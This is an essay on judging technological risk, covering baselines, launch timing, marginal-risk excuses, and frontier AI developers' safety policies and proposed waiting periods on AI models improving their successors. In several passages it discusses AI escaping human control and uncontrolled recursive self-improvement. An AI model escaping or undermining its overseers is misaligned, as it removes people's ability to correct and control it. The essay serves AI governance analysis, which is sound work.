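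This objection would be serious for a car that was only 10% safer, but it matters much less for Waymo's results. In a comparison of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer claims for bodily injury than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent models, so newer equipment explains very little of the difference. Drunk drivers don't explain much either. Taking 28% off the human figure for serious crashes to account for them would lower it from 58 to about 42, and Waymo's three would still be about 93% lower.

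Koopman and Widen also worry about who gets hurt. In another of their examples, road deaths fall by half, but every person harmed is a child getting on or off a school bus. Waymo's figures partly ease this worry, since injuries to pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists all fell steeply. But Waymo doesn't give separate results for children, wheelchair users or road workers, so its averages could still hide a problem for one of these groups.

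A fleet with a good average safety record can still drive carelessly. Suppose automated cars cut pedestrian deaths by 90%, but cause all the remaining deaths by rolling through stop signs. A person who killed someone that way would have failed to take ordinary care and so be negligent, even after thirty years of safe driving. It is not obvious why a company should be able to defend itself with its fleet's average safety record.

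The stop-sign problem would also be a recurring defect, because it would cause similar crashes that the company could prevent at reasonable cost. None of this shows that people would be better off without the cars. A ban would be hard to defend if it were the only alternative, since it would lose the 90% reduction. But regulators can usually allow the cars and order the company to fix the fault.

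Every car runs the same software, so a fault can also affect many of them at once. Koopman and Widen mention a faulty update, or a power cut that disables a city's traffic lights, either of which could cause a cluster of severe crashes. Human drivers mostly make mistakes one at a time. A long record of scattered crashes is therefore little evidence of how often a whole fleet will fail together.

### How much safer do people want the cars to be?

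Survey respondents generally want much more than a 10% improvement. Liu and colleagues (2018) asked 499 people about different levels of traffic risk. According to Koopman and Widen's summary, the public might tolerate automated cars that were four to five times as safe as human drivers, but would broadly accept the risk only if the cars were about a hundred times as safe. Waymo's cars are between five and six times as safe as human drivers on crashes with any injury, so they would meet the lower standard but not the higher one.

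In three experiments with 4,566 participants, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) traced these demands partly to distrust of algorithms and partly to people believing they drive better than average. Someone who thinks they drive unusually safely has little reason to switch to a car that is slightly safer than most drivers. But not everyone who thinks this can be right, and a regulator deciding for everyone has to use the actual crash rate.

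In *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman thinks the public won't judge the cars by statistics. He expects people to ask after each serious crash whether they would have avoided it themselves, and to give the cars no credit for crashes that didn't happen.

His main example is a 2023 accident involving Cruise, then one of Waymo's competitors. A human driver hit a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi ran the pedestrian over and stopped, then drove off, dragging the person underneath. Autonomous Vehicle International notes that Cruise had to shut down its operations despite claiming that its data showed a dramatic safety advantage. The company's lack of openness about the dragging was also a major factor, so the case does not prove that one terrible crash always outweighs good safety data.

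Koopman is mostly predicting what people will accept rather than arguing about what they should accept. He imagines robotaxis that reduce American road deaths from 40,000 to 40, with all 40 caused by horrific accidents that no human driver would have had. He suspects that the public might reject them, but allows that the benefit might justify them. It surely would, unless there were a way to prevent the 40 deaths without giving up the 39,960 lives saved.

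### Why catastrophes are different

Waymo could build up its record only because serious crashes are common. Human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance, so Waymo's three are strong evidence that its cars are safer. We can't get this kind of evidence about catastrophes. If a technology with a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe arrives and nothing goes wrong, we learn very little, since there would probably have been no catastrophe even if the chance had been 20%. We also have no second civilisation without the technology to compare ours with, whereas Waymo's cars could be compared with people driving in Phoenix at the same time.

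Mistakes about self-driving cars are also easier to correct. Crash deaths are irreversible, but a city can start with a small fleet and remove it if the results are bad. When Cruise stopped operating, other companies carried on. A global catastrophe, however, might destroy the institutions that would have learned from it. The self-driving failure most like such a catastrophe is one that affects a whole fleet at once, and Waymo's 271 million miles provide the least evidence about that kind of failure.

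## Is beating the present enough if a safer option exists?

A regulator can order a repair for the self-driving cars that roll through stop signs, instead of banning them or accepting them as they are. Most decisions about risky technology include similar options, such as a delay, a different design or another way of removing the same danger. A technology can make the world safer than it is today and still be more dangerous than one of these options.

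Fischhoff and colleagues (1981) argued in *Acceptable risk* that people accept options, each with its own risks, benefits and costs, rather than risks in isolation. A patient who agrees to an operation with a 2% chance of death has decided only that it is better than the other available treatments, not that a 2% chance of death is acceptable. If surgeons then develop a version with a 0.5% chance of death that is no worse in any other way, the patient should refuse the old operation, even though it is no more dangerous than before.

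On this view, no level of risk is acceptable in itself, however small. In a 1994 article, also called *Acceptable Risk*, Fischhoff challenged the "de minimis" idea that some risks are too small to matter. He argued that people should consider a risk together with the technology's benefits, and that nobody should decide what is acceptable without considering the views of everyone who may be exposed. A tiny risk could then be unacceptable because it brings no benefit or could be avoided without giving anything up, and a large one could be acceptable because every other option is worse.

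The comparative standard compares the technology only with a baseline. If the baseline is the century without the technology, the comparison leaves out every safer way of getting the same protection. The standard's supporters treat refusing the technology as a choice that needs a justification, but so does launching it today. If launching later or launching something else would lead to fewer expected deaths, the people who want to launch today have to justify the additional expected deaths.

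### When to launch

The simplest alternative is to launch the same technology later, after more safety work. A simple model of this choice, developed in debates about superintelligence, also applies to other technologies.

Let h be the background risk per year that the technology would remove, and let p be the transition risk. Safety work reduces p at a rate of r a year. If the launch comes after t years, the chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is

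e^(−ht) × (1 − p)

Waiting a little longer has a cost and a benefit. The cost is h(1 − p) a year, because a background catastrophe might strike first and spoil a launch that would have gone well. The benefit is rp a year, the rate at which the launch becomes safer. While p is high, the benefit is larger and it pays to wait. Survival is highest when the two are equal:

h(1 − p) = rp, which gives p = h/(h + r)

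In the invented example, background risk is 0.2% a year before the launch and 0.05% a year afterwards, so the technology lowers this annual risk by 0.15 percentage points. If safety work reduces the transition risk by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when that risk has fallen to 0.0015/0.1015, or about 1.5%. Starting from 5%, this takes about 12 years.

| Launch | Transition risk at launch | Total risk over the century |
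|---|---|---|
| Now | 5.0% | 9.6% |
| After 5 years | 3.0% | 8.5% |
| After 12 years | 1.5% | 8.0% |
| After 20 years | 0.7% | 8.3% |
| After 30 years | 0.2% | 9.3% |
| After 50 years | 0.03% | 11.8% |
| Never | none | 18.1% |

Launching now easily passes the comparative standard, but if a catastrophe would kill a billion people, it also means more than 16 million more expected deaths than waiting 12 years. The exact date matters less, since any launch between about 5 and 20 years from now is within roughly half a percentage point of the best result. Waiting more than about 33 years is worse than launching now, because the accumulated background risk outweighs the gains from safety work.

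The comparative standard does much worse when the technology starts out more dangerous. With a transition risk of 13%, launching now gives a total risk of about 17%, still below the 18% for never launching. Waiting 22 years, until the transition risk reaches the same 1.5%, would lower the total to about 9%. Launching now therefore meets the standard even though it carries nearly twice the risk of waiting.

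The case for waiting depends on safety work continuing to succeed. In the original example, if safety work reduced the transition risk by less than about 2.9% a year, it would be best to launch at once. If the work went well for five years and then stalled for good, it would be best to launch when it stalled, with the transition risk at 3%, because further delay would add background risk without making the launch safer. In practice, it may be hard to tell a permanent stall from a temporary one. If the transition risk stuck above about 14%, it would be better not to launch at all. Waiting also gains little if a technology becomes safer mainly through use, as Kalra and Groves assumed of self-driving cars.

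A higher background risk shortens the best wait. If the background risk were 0.35% a year instead of 0.2%, the best time to launch would be after about five years, at a transition risk of 2.9%. Above about 0.58% a year, it would be best to launch immediately. The decision depends on the danger at the time, so a forecast that background risk will be much higher in twenty years is a reason to have the technology ready by then, but not to launch it today.

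The rule can also give different people different answers. A government that fears its own destruction in a war may face a much higher background risk than humanity as a whole. If it cares mainly about its own survival, it will want to launch sooner than is best for everyone else.

All this counts only survival; Bostrom's 2026 timing models, which add the benefits to people alive today, often favour moving faster.

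### Lesser evils

Instead of launching the technology now or waiting, society could reduce background risk in other ways. In the example, halving that risk to 0.1% a year, by means that add no danger of their own, would lower total risk over the century to about 9.5%, slightly below the risk of launching now. If arms control and better pandemic defences could do this, the technology would not be needed to reach that level of safety.

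The debate over solar geoengineering has centered on a safer alternative, cutting greenhouse gas emissions. For decades, most researchers thought deliberately manipulating the climate would be a bad idea. In 2006 the climate scientist and Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen reopened the question in an article. One argument for research is that the largest emitters probably won't cut their emissions enough, so people may one day have to choose between geoengineering and a climate catastrophe. Geoengineering would be the lesser evil, the argument goes, so we should do the research now to give them the option.

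The philosopher Stephen Gardiner named this the "arm the future" argument and criticised it in *Is “Arming the Future” with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?* (2010). The paper opens with Benjamin Franklin's remark that reason lets people "find or make a Reason for everything" they want to do. Anyone making the argument has to show that the emergency is likely, that geoengineering would probably prevent it, that nothing else would, and that the side effects would be small by comparison. If a worldwide programme of clean energy or help for threatened countries would do better, geoengineering is not the lesser evil, even if it is less bad than the one alternative the argument mentions.

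Gardiner also thinks the argument hides much of what is ethically at stake, including whether doing a lesser evil has further moral implications. The emergency would come about because people who could have cut emissions chose not to, unlike a natural disaster such as an asteroid strike. Even if their descendants were right to use geoengineering, the people who left them with that choice would still be to blame. They might also owe more, such as payment for the damage geoengineering did.

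Gardiner's remaining worry is about who finds the argument convincing. He calls climate change a "perfect moral storm", in which today's emitters gain from emissions whose worst effects fall on other people, many of them not yet born. Emitters therefore have a motive to believe that their successors will be able to cool the planet, and we should be suspicious of an argument that suits them so well. The suspicion is reasonable, but a convenient argument may still be sound. Betz (2011), in *The case for climate engineering research*, took a more neutral approach, setting out the argument's assumptions so that readers could see which objections undermine it.

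The same problem can arise with any technology judged by the comparative standard, because the people who want the technology may also influence the baseline. A government that neglects arms control leaves background risk higher than it needs to be, which makes a new protective technology look better by comparison.

### What if nobody will choose the safer option?

Supporters of geoengineering research can reply that deep emissions cuts would be better but no major emitter will make them, so comparing geoengineering with such cuts doesn't help us decide what to do.

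How good this reply is depends on who makes it. A small island state can't make the large emitters cut their emissions, so its government can't choose a world of deep cuts. A large emitter that gives the same reply is describing its own decision not to cut. It is like a man who has been drinking and says that, since he is going to drive home anyway, he should at least take the quiet road. The quiet road is the better route, and a passenger who can't stop him should recommend it. But he could still take a taxi, and his refusal to take one doesn't justify the drive.

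A safer alternative can also be more or less likely to win political agreement. Suppose that the one in the invented example would lower background risk to 0.05% a year with no transition risk, for a total of about 5% over the century, but that governments might never agree to it. If holding out for it meant giving up the technology for good, launching now would be safer unless the chance of agreement were at least 64%.

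But governments rarely have to hold out forever. They could spend ten years trying to reach an agreement and launch the technology if they failed. Even if the technology became no safer in the meantime, total risk would be about 11% if they failed and about 6% if they succeeded, compared with 9.6% for launching now. Trying would therefore be worthwhile if it had at least a 29% chance of success. So the fact that a safer option probably won't happen is often a poor reason to dismiss it, provided there is time to try it first.

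### A waiting period for AI

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has called for a slowdown on much the same grounds as the timing rule. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that AI developers should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. His November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. Amodei thinks that developers' choices determine the size of the risk and that the right ones can make it "very small".

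Amodei's main new proposal concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models. AI companies already use their models for parts of this work. He fears that a model might soon build its successor, which would build the next, without people understanding or controlling the process. He wants a law that would make companies wait before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future ones. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially.

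Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, its researchers can still use the new model for safety and security work during that time. This is sensible because the benefit of waiting depends on how fast safety improves, and a stronger model may speed that up. The company has also delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January at the earliest. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Amodei said the delay had helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in Anthropic's internal systems.

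Many critics think the wait is far too short. Amodei had hoped in September that pacing might gain "an extra year or two". Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposed that AI would escape human control after six more generations of models. Six waits of 14 days would postpone that by 84 days. This assumes that research stops during each wait, but a company can continue its research using its previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, allowed for this by using an existing model of how AI progress might accelerate. They estimated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126.

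The value of a 126-day delay depends on the pace of safety work. If that work cuts the risk by 10% a year, as in the invented example, the delay would reduce a transition risk of 5% only to about 4.8%. At the much faster pace in *Agreements Have a Clock*, it would reduce the risk to about 3.5%. Such a short delay would make much difference only if safety work moved at close to that faster pace.

Longer waits are possible. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) mentions a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that companies should do AI research only with models trained at least nine months earlier. annawang's own version starts at 10 days and might rise to 90. During that time, a company could continue training a new model but use it only for safety testing. annawang argues that blocking training as well would encourage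 companies to submit fewer versions for testing, and would let improvements in method accumulate and be applied all at once when training resumed.

A fixed wait also differs from the timing rule, which recommends launching once the danger has fallen far enough, however long that takes. Another of Amodei's proposals is closer to the rule. The law would set capability thresholds and block the training or use of models that crossed them without matching gains in safety and security. A company could then not just wait out the 60 days and carry on. But someone would have to judge whether the gains were large enough, which is harder than checking that 60 days have passed.

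Other critics object to who would benefit from the rules or who would write them. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would serve the companies it was supposed to restrain. In a post quoted in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), Sacks argued that large companies could absorb the fixed costs but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so this objection seems weak for most small firms. It is stronger for a new company trying to reach the frontier.

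Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, responded to the first essay by asking whether the AI industry should regulate itself at all, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. His objection resembles Gardiner's suspicion of convenient arguments, since a company that helped create the danger is now proposing how much caution is enough. The November plan partly answers Karpf, because it would let the government or licensed outside testers block a release or a training run.

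The deepest disagreement is about which options to compare. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that AI can be built safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimistic view more than he argues for it. Häggström agrees that three extra months of life would be welcome if the only alternative were full speed ahead, but points out that Anthropic could also abandon the project. He compares Amodei's plan to slowing down slightly while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop.

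Writing for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate one. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

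This is the strategy of trying the safer option first and keeping the riskier one in reserve. It needed only a 29% chance of success in the invented example, where the technology stayed unused during the attempt. If only one country paused, rivals might carry on, so the chance of success would have to be higher.

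## Does a risk count for less if others would create it anyway?

Rivals matter when a company decides whether to launch a technology, as well as when a country decides whether to pause. A company about to release something dangerous can often say, truthfully, that a competitor already sells something similar, so its own release will change very little. This is a claim about marginal risk, the risk that one product or actor adds to what is already present. The size of the marginal risk depends on how much risk the company counts as already present.

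Two hypothetical companies, A and B, have AI models that could help someone start a pandemic. Without advanced AI, the chance of a catastrophic attack would be 0.20% a year. It would be 0.50% if attackers had only what anyone can find or download online today, including free AI models, and 0.80% if they could also use B's model. A's current model raises it to 0.82%. A wants to replace that model with a better one, which would raise it to 0.85%. A has a rule that no release may add more than 0.1 percentage points.

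| What A compares the release with | Annual risk at that baseline | Points added | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advanced AI | 0.20% | 0.65 | No |
| The open web, including free models | 0.50% | 0.35 | No |
| The open web and B's model | 0.80% | 0.05 | Yes |
| The present, including A's previous model | 0.82% | 0.03 | Yes |

The annual risk after the release is 0.85% whichever baseline A picks, but the choice of baseline decides whether the release passes.

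The right baseline depends partly on who is deciding. If A wants to know what its own decision will change, it should include B's model in the baseline. Cancelling A's new model would prevent only 0.03 points of risk, and even closing down would prevent only 0.05. A government that could regulate A, B and the free models together should instead compare the present with a world without advanced AI, because it could prevent much more of the danger.

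The companies' marginal risks also don't add up to the risk they create together. Suppose A's new model would be as useful to attackers as B's, so that the risk would be 0.80% with either model alone and 0.85% with both. Each company can then report a marginal risk of 0.05 percentage points, although together they have added 0.35 points to the original 0.50%. An attacker needs only one model, so each seems to add little risk as long as the other is on sale.

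Companies can mix baselines within a single set of rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) used the online resources of 2023 as the baseline for judging whether a model gave dangerous help to amateur weapon-makers. But when Anthropic tested its safeguards, it asked whether attackers could get much more help from the model than from "other available tools", which by 2025 could include competitors' models.

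### How small steps add up

A moving baseline can let risk climb without limit. Suppose the annual risk starts at 0.2%, and no release may raise it by more than 0.1 points above its level just before that release. Twenty releases that each add exactly 0.1 points would all pass, bringing the annual risk to 2.2%. If it stayed there for a century, the chance of catastrophe would be about 89%, compared with 18% at the original level.

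If the baseline had stayed at 0.2%, the first release would have used up the whole allowance and the second would have exceeded it. A fixed limit of 1% a year would have allowed eight releases but not a ninth.

Companies A and B could also take turns making the twenty releases, each adding 0.1 points to the level the other had just reached. A reckless release by one company makes it easier for the other to justify one. If B's release adds a whole point, an equally reckless release by A would then add almost nothing, because attackers already have B's.

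A company can avoid this by keeping the baseline fixed. The European experts on automated cars did this by comparing every software update with conventional driving instead of with the previous version. Anthropic said it used the world of 2023 as its baseline to see how much risk the current generations of models were creating, although it admitted that the comparison was hard to make in practice. A fixed baseline also becomes less useful for some decisions as time passes. In 2036, a comparison with 2023 will show how much risk AI has created since then, but not how much of that risk one company could prevent by cancelling one product.

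### Anthropic drops a promise

The history of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, shows what can happen to a fixed limit when rivals may not keep to one. From 2023, the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". This was a fixed limit on the risk from Anthropic's own models, though Anthropic chose the level and defined it by the safeguards required, not by a probability.

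Despite the promise, a footnote to version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to act. This exception was broader than the one in the original policy, which, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe.

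Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped the unilateral promise. Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. More powerful models had arrived by the time longer laboratory studies finished. The uncertainty made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act. Anthropic also thought that one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards it would need later, citing a RAND report that found security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

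The main argument for the change is that AI safety is a collective action problem, in which companies would all be safer if they acted together but have little reason to act alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation hasn't arisen yet. The argument also assumes that the safety research and influence a company keeps by staying in the race outweigh the danger it adds, which is a factual claim that needs its own evidence.

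Anthropic has revised the policy four times since then, and on 2 December 2026 it still listed version 3.4, from July, as current. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also requires regular Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks, so the main standard is now to balance the two.

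### When Anthropic may appeal to its rivals

Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that the risks from its own systems are relatively lower given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The word "unavoidably" is open to dispute, because two companies that can't individually avoid the risk from each other's models could avoid both risks by acting together.

If the risk from AI across the industry is high, and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by its small marginal contribution, Anthropic must publish four further things:

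- how its models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors
- how the comparison affected its assessment
- what benefits, if any, come from continuing
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve a Risk Report. If marginal risk plays a major part in the decision, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee Anthropic, must also approve it. Anthropic has promised to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little marginal risk. In the invented example, A would have to report the absolute risk of 0.85% as well as the marginal risk of 0.05 points.

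The requirement to state benefits could matter more than it seems to, because a company that counts only its marginal risk should also count only its marginal benefits. If a rival's model would help attackers nearly as much, it would probably also help doctors and engineers nearly as much. The company can't fairly weigh everything its model does for medicine against only the small amount of danger it adds beyond the rival's model.

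Anthropic has also made promises that depend on its position in the race. If it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment until it has that argument, unless it comes to believe that it no longer has a significant lead. This fits the reasoning about marginal risk, since a company without rivals can't say that someone else would create the danger anyway.

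A model counts as highly capable if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. One way to cross it is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because of automation and in a way that seems likely to bring further acceleration. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that Anthropic announced in a financial filing in November that it had met this threshold, judging by what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had already reviewed the evidence about Anthropic's July models in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low but thought they might plausibly have crossed the threshold.

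Anthropic said in the filing that it was still working out what meeting the threshold implied. The promise to delay also requires clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, which will be hard to get if competitors keep their best models secret. Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough information to tell whether the promise applies.

### Was dropping the promise a mistake?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, accepts that its biggest change is the move away from an implied promise to pause whenever necessary to keep risks low. He defends the change by emphasising how much effort Anthropic's existing safeguards took and arguing that some higher security standards are not yet achievable. He also doubts that sufficient regulation is coming. Another argument for the change is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold,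 since admitting it could mean very costly safeguards or a pause.

Williams and Freund, writing on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They still think it makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They argue that a pause would have been a credible warning to everyone else, and that a report admitting the risk is too high while defending a release won't have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without becoming more open. But they doubt that Anthropic would have honoured the old promise, and think it better to be honest about that. They think that leaving the promise in place and then using the exception would have encouraged Anthropic to argue that its marginal risk was small "even when it wasn't".

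That last point also counts against the new policy, because a company that wants to go ahead in a dangerous industry still benefits from finding that its own contribution to the risk is small. The extra disclosures and approvals make a bad argument easier to catch, but Anthropic normally does the analysis itself. Williams and Freund warn that it will be "grading its own homework". Anthropic must get an outside review only if the Trust asks for one, or if a Risk Report both covers highly capable models and leaves out important information.

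Since then, Anthropic has shown that it may hold back even when it hasn't promised to. On 30 November 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. This is some evidence against the fear that Anthropic would always use its rivals as an excuse to go ahead. But it can end this voluntary pause whenever it likes, and pausing releases doesn't remove the risks from models that its own staff use.

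### What other developers and the EU require

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading AI companies agreed to define in advance which risks they would consider intolerable. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung have argued for using explicit limits on risk to help set such thresholds. Most of the companies' resulting rules are written as fixed limits, but several make allowances for what other companies do.

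The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required enough safeguards to sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before OpenAI released a highly capable model. If a rival released a comparable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could relax its own, but only after confirming what the rival had done and announcing the change publicly. OpenAI also had to judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it had to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. If two companies both followed this last condition, they couldn't take turns undercutting each other, because neither could let its safeguards become as weak as the other's.

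In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. A safety case could support any of the three standards. For example, one company could use it to show that risk is below a fixed limit, and another to show that its model adds little to what is already available.

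Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework also started from a fixed limit, requiring an approved safety case before general release of any model that reached a "critical capability level" for misuse. But Google DeepMind warned that some measures do much less good if only one company adopts them, and that whether it adopted the framework's protocols might depend on what other companies did.

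The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with EU law. A company that signs it must define its criteria for acceptable risk in advance, usually as tiers of model capability, and include a safety margin. It may go ahead only if it judges the risks from its model acceptable. This is also a fixed limit, although the company proposes it.

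The Code also lets a company skip some of the assessment work, such as certain outside evaluations, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company must normally have already assessed the reference model's risks in full and found them acceptable. The new model must score no more than negligibly higher on relevant capability tests and have no known differences that could be expected to increase the risk. Requiring a full assessment of the reference model prevents these negligible margins from adding up across a chain of models, each given only a shortened assessment against the one before.

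| Rules | Main standard | How other models can affect the result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | Fixed limit | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival lacked equivalent ones |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | Balancing, with a fixed limit if Anthropic has a clear lead | Small marginal risk can help justify going ahead, with extra disclosures |
| OpenAI (2025) | Fixed limit | OpenAI could relax its safeguards but had to stay more protective than the rival |
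| Google DeepMind (2025) | Fixed limit | Google DeepMind might not adopt measures that others rejected |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Fixed limit, proposed by the company | A safe reference model can shorten the assessment |

The companies' exceptions apply when a rival has already made the world more dangerous, so they are most likely to relax their limits when total risk is high. A defender of the exceptions can reply that keeping to the limits also does the least good then, because attackers can use the rival's model. Both points are true, and which one matters more depends on whether "someone else would have done the same" is ever an excuse.

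### "If I don't, someone else will"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed this excuse in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. In his best-known example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch, each with a bowl of a hundred beans. Each bandit steals one bowl and clearly harms someone. On the next raid, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has made a noticeable difference to any of them.

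Glover thought it absurd that the second method should excuse the bandits. A harm too small to notice still counts as a fraction of the whole, so each bandit remains responsible for a hundred beans. By the same reasoning, each of the twenty releases should count for the 0.1 points it adds, even if that amount seems trivial on its own.

The bean example doesn't settle the case of A and B, because a bandit who stays at home leaves a hundred beans in the village, whereas if A withdraws, attackers switch to B's model. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) has a closer example. Two people, X and Y, shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. X and Y can each truthfully say that the man would have died anyway, so if making no difference were an excuse, neither would have done anything wrong.

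Parfit answers that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference by itself. He holds responsible the smallest group who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. In the shooting, that group is X and Y. In the invented example, one company's withdrawal would lower the risk by 0.05 points, and both companies' withdrawal would lower it by 0.35. On Parfit's view, A and B are jointly responsible for the other 0.30 points, which neither company's marginal risk includes. Minnesota's supreme court reached a similar result in 1920, when it held that a railway company could be liable for a fire it started that merged with another before burning a man's property, even if the other fire would have destroyed the property anyway.

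Parfit also gives the best example for the other side. X has tricked a man into drinking poison, which will soon kill him painfully. Y can save someone else's life, but only by doing something that kills the poisoned man immediately and painlessly. Parfit thinks Y acts rightly, since X alone has ensured that the man will soon die. If Y refused, Y would avoid killing anyone, but one more person would die and nobody would benefit, so refusing isn't obviously admirable.

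A company that joins a dangerous race to make it safer claims to be like Y. Amodei argues that a careful AI company could make the overall risk lower than if it didn't exist. He expects such a company to start a "Race to the Top", in which rivals adopt its safety methods and copy its good practices to attract staff and customers. As evidence, he says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had persuaded them. After a few had done so, he writes, those companies almost always became more interested in the practice.

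This is a better argument than "someone else will" because, if it is right, taking part would reduce the danger rather than add a little to it. But Y can do nothing about the poison, and X did not administer it because of anything Y was going to do, whereas AI companies influence each other. Amodei acknowledges that a leading company can do more to raise its rivals' safety standards but also speeds up the whole field.

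Those influences can change the answer. In the invented example, A's marginal risk is 0.05 points if B would carry on regardless. Any chance that B would withdraw because A did raises A's expected contribution, which exceeds A's limit of 0.1 points once that chance is above about one in six. Alternatively, A's example might persuade B to adopt safeguards that cut the annual risk with both models on sale to 0.70%. A would then be reducing the risk, which would be 0.80% with B alone. A calculation that takes B's behaviour as given leaves out both possibilities.

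Even if Anthropic reduces the overall risk, that only means the world is safer than it would be without Anthropic. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz remarks that one can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". The company also had other options, such as doing safety research without advancing the frontier.

Parfit's point about joint harm gives A and B a strong reason to stop together. It gives A a weaker reason to stop alone, if B would carry on and almost nobody would be safer. But A can offer to stop if B does, and refusing even to offer is much harder to defend than refusing to stop alone. Anthropic has promised something similar. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic will match their overall level of safety or delay its own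 models until it can.

This promise is weak because one reckless competitor releases Anthropic from it. If every company promised only to follow the others, they could all keep their promises without becoming more careful, because nobody would have to go first. A law that bound all of them would avoid this problem, so Williams and Freund conclude that, by its own reasoning, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

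## Can the two risks be estimated well enough to compare?

The invented example puts the background risk at 0.2% a year and the risk from introducing the technology at 5%, but nobody knows the real figures for any transformative technology. Scientists can set a fairly firm upper limit on the risk from natural dangers, but most of the background risk probably comes from people, and estimates of the risk from advanced AI differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

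### What humanity's survival shows

The best evidence about the risk of human extinction from natural dangers, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, is how long humans have already survived. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used this to estimate how high the risk could be. Our species has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the risk were one in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At one in 87,000 a year, the chance would be about 10%, so the true rate is probably lower than that too. If we count instead from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the rate that gives a 10% chance of survival falls to one in 870,000 a year.

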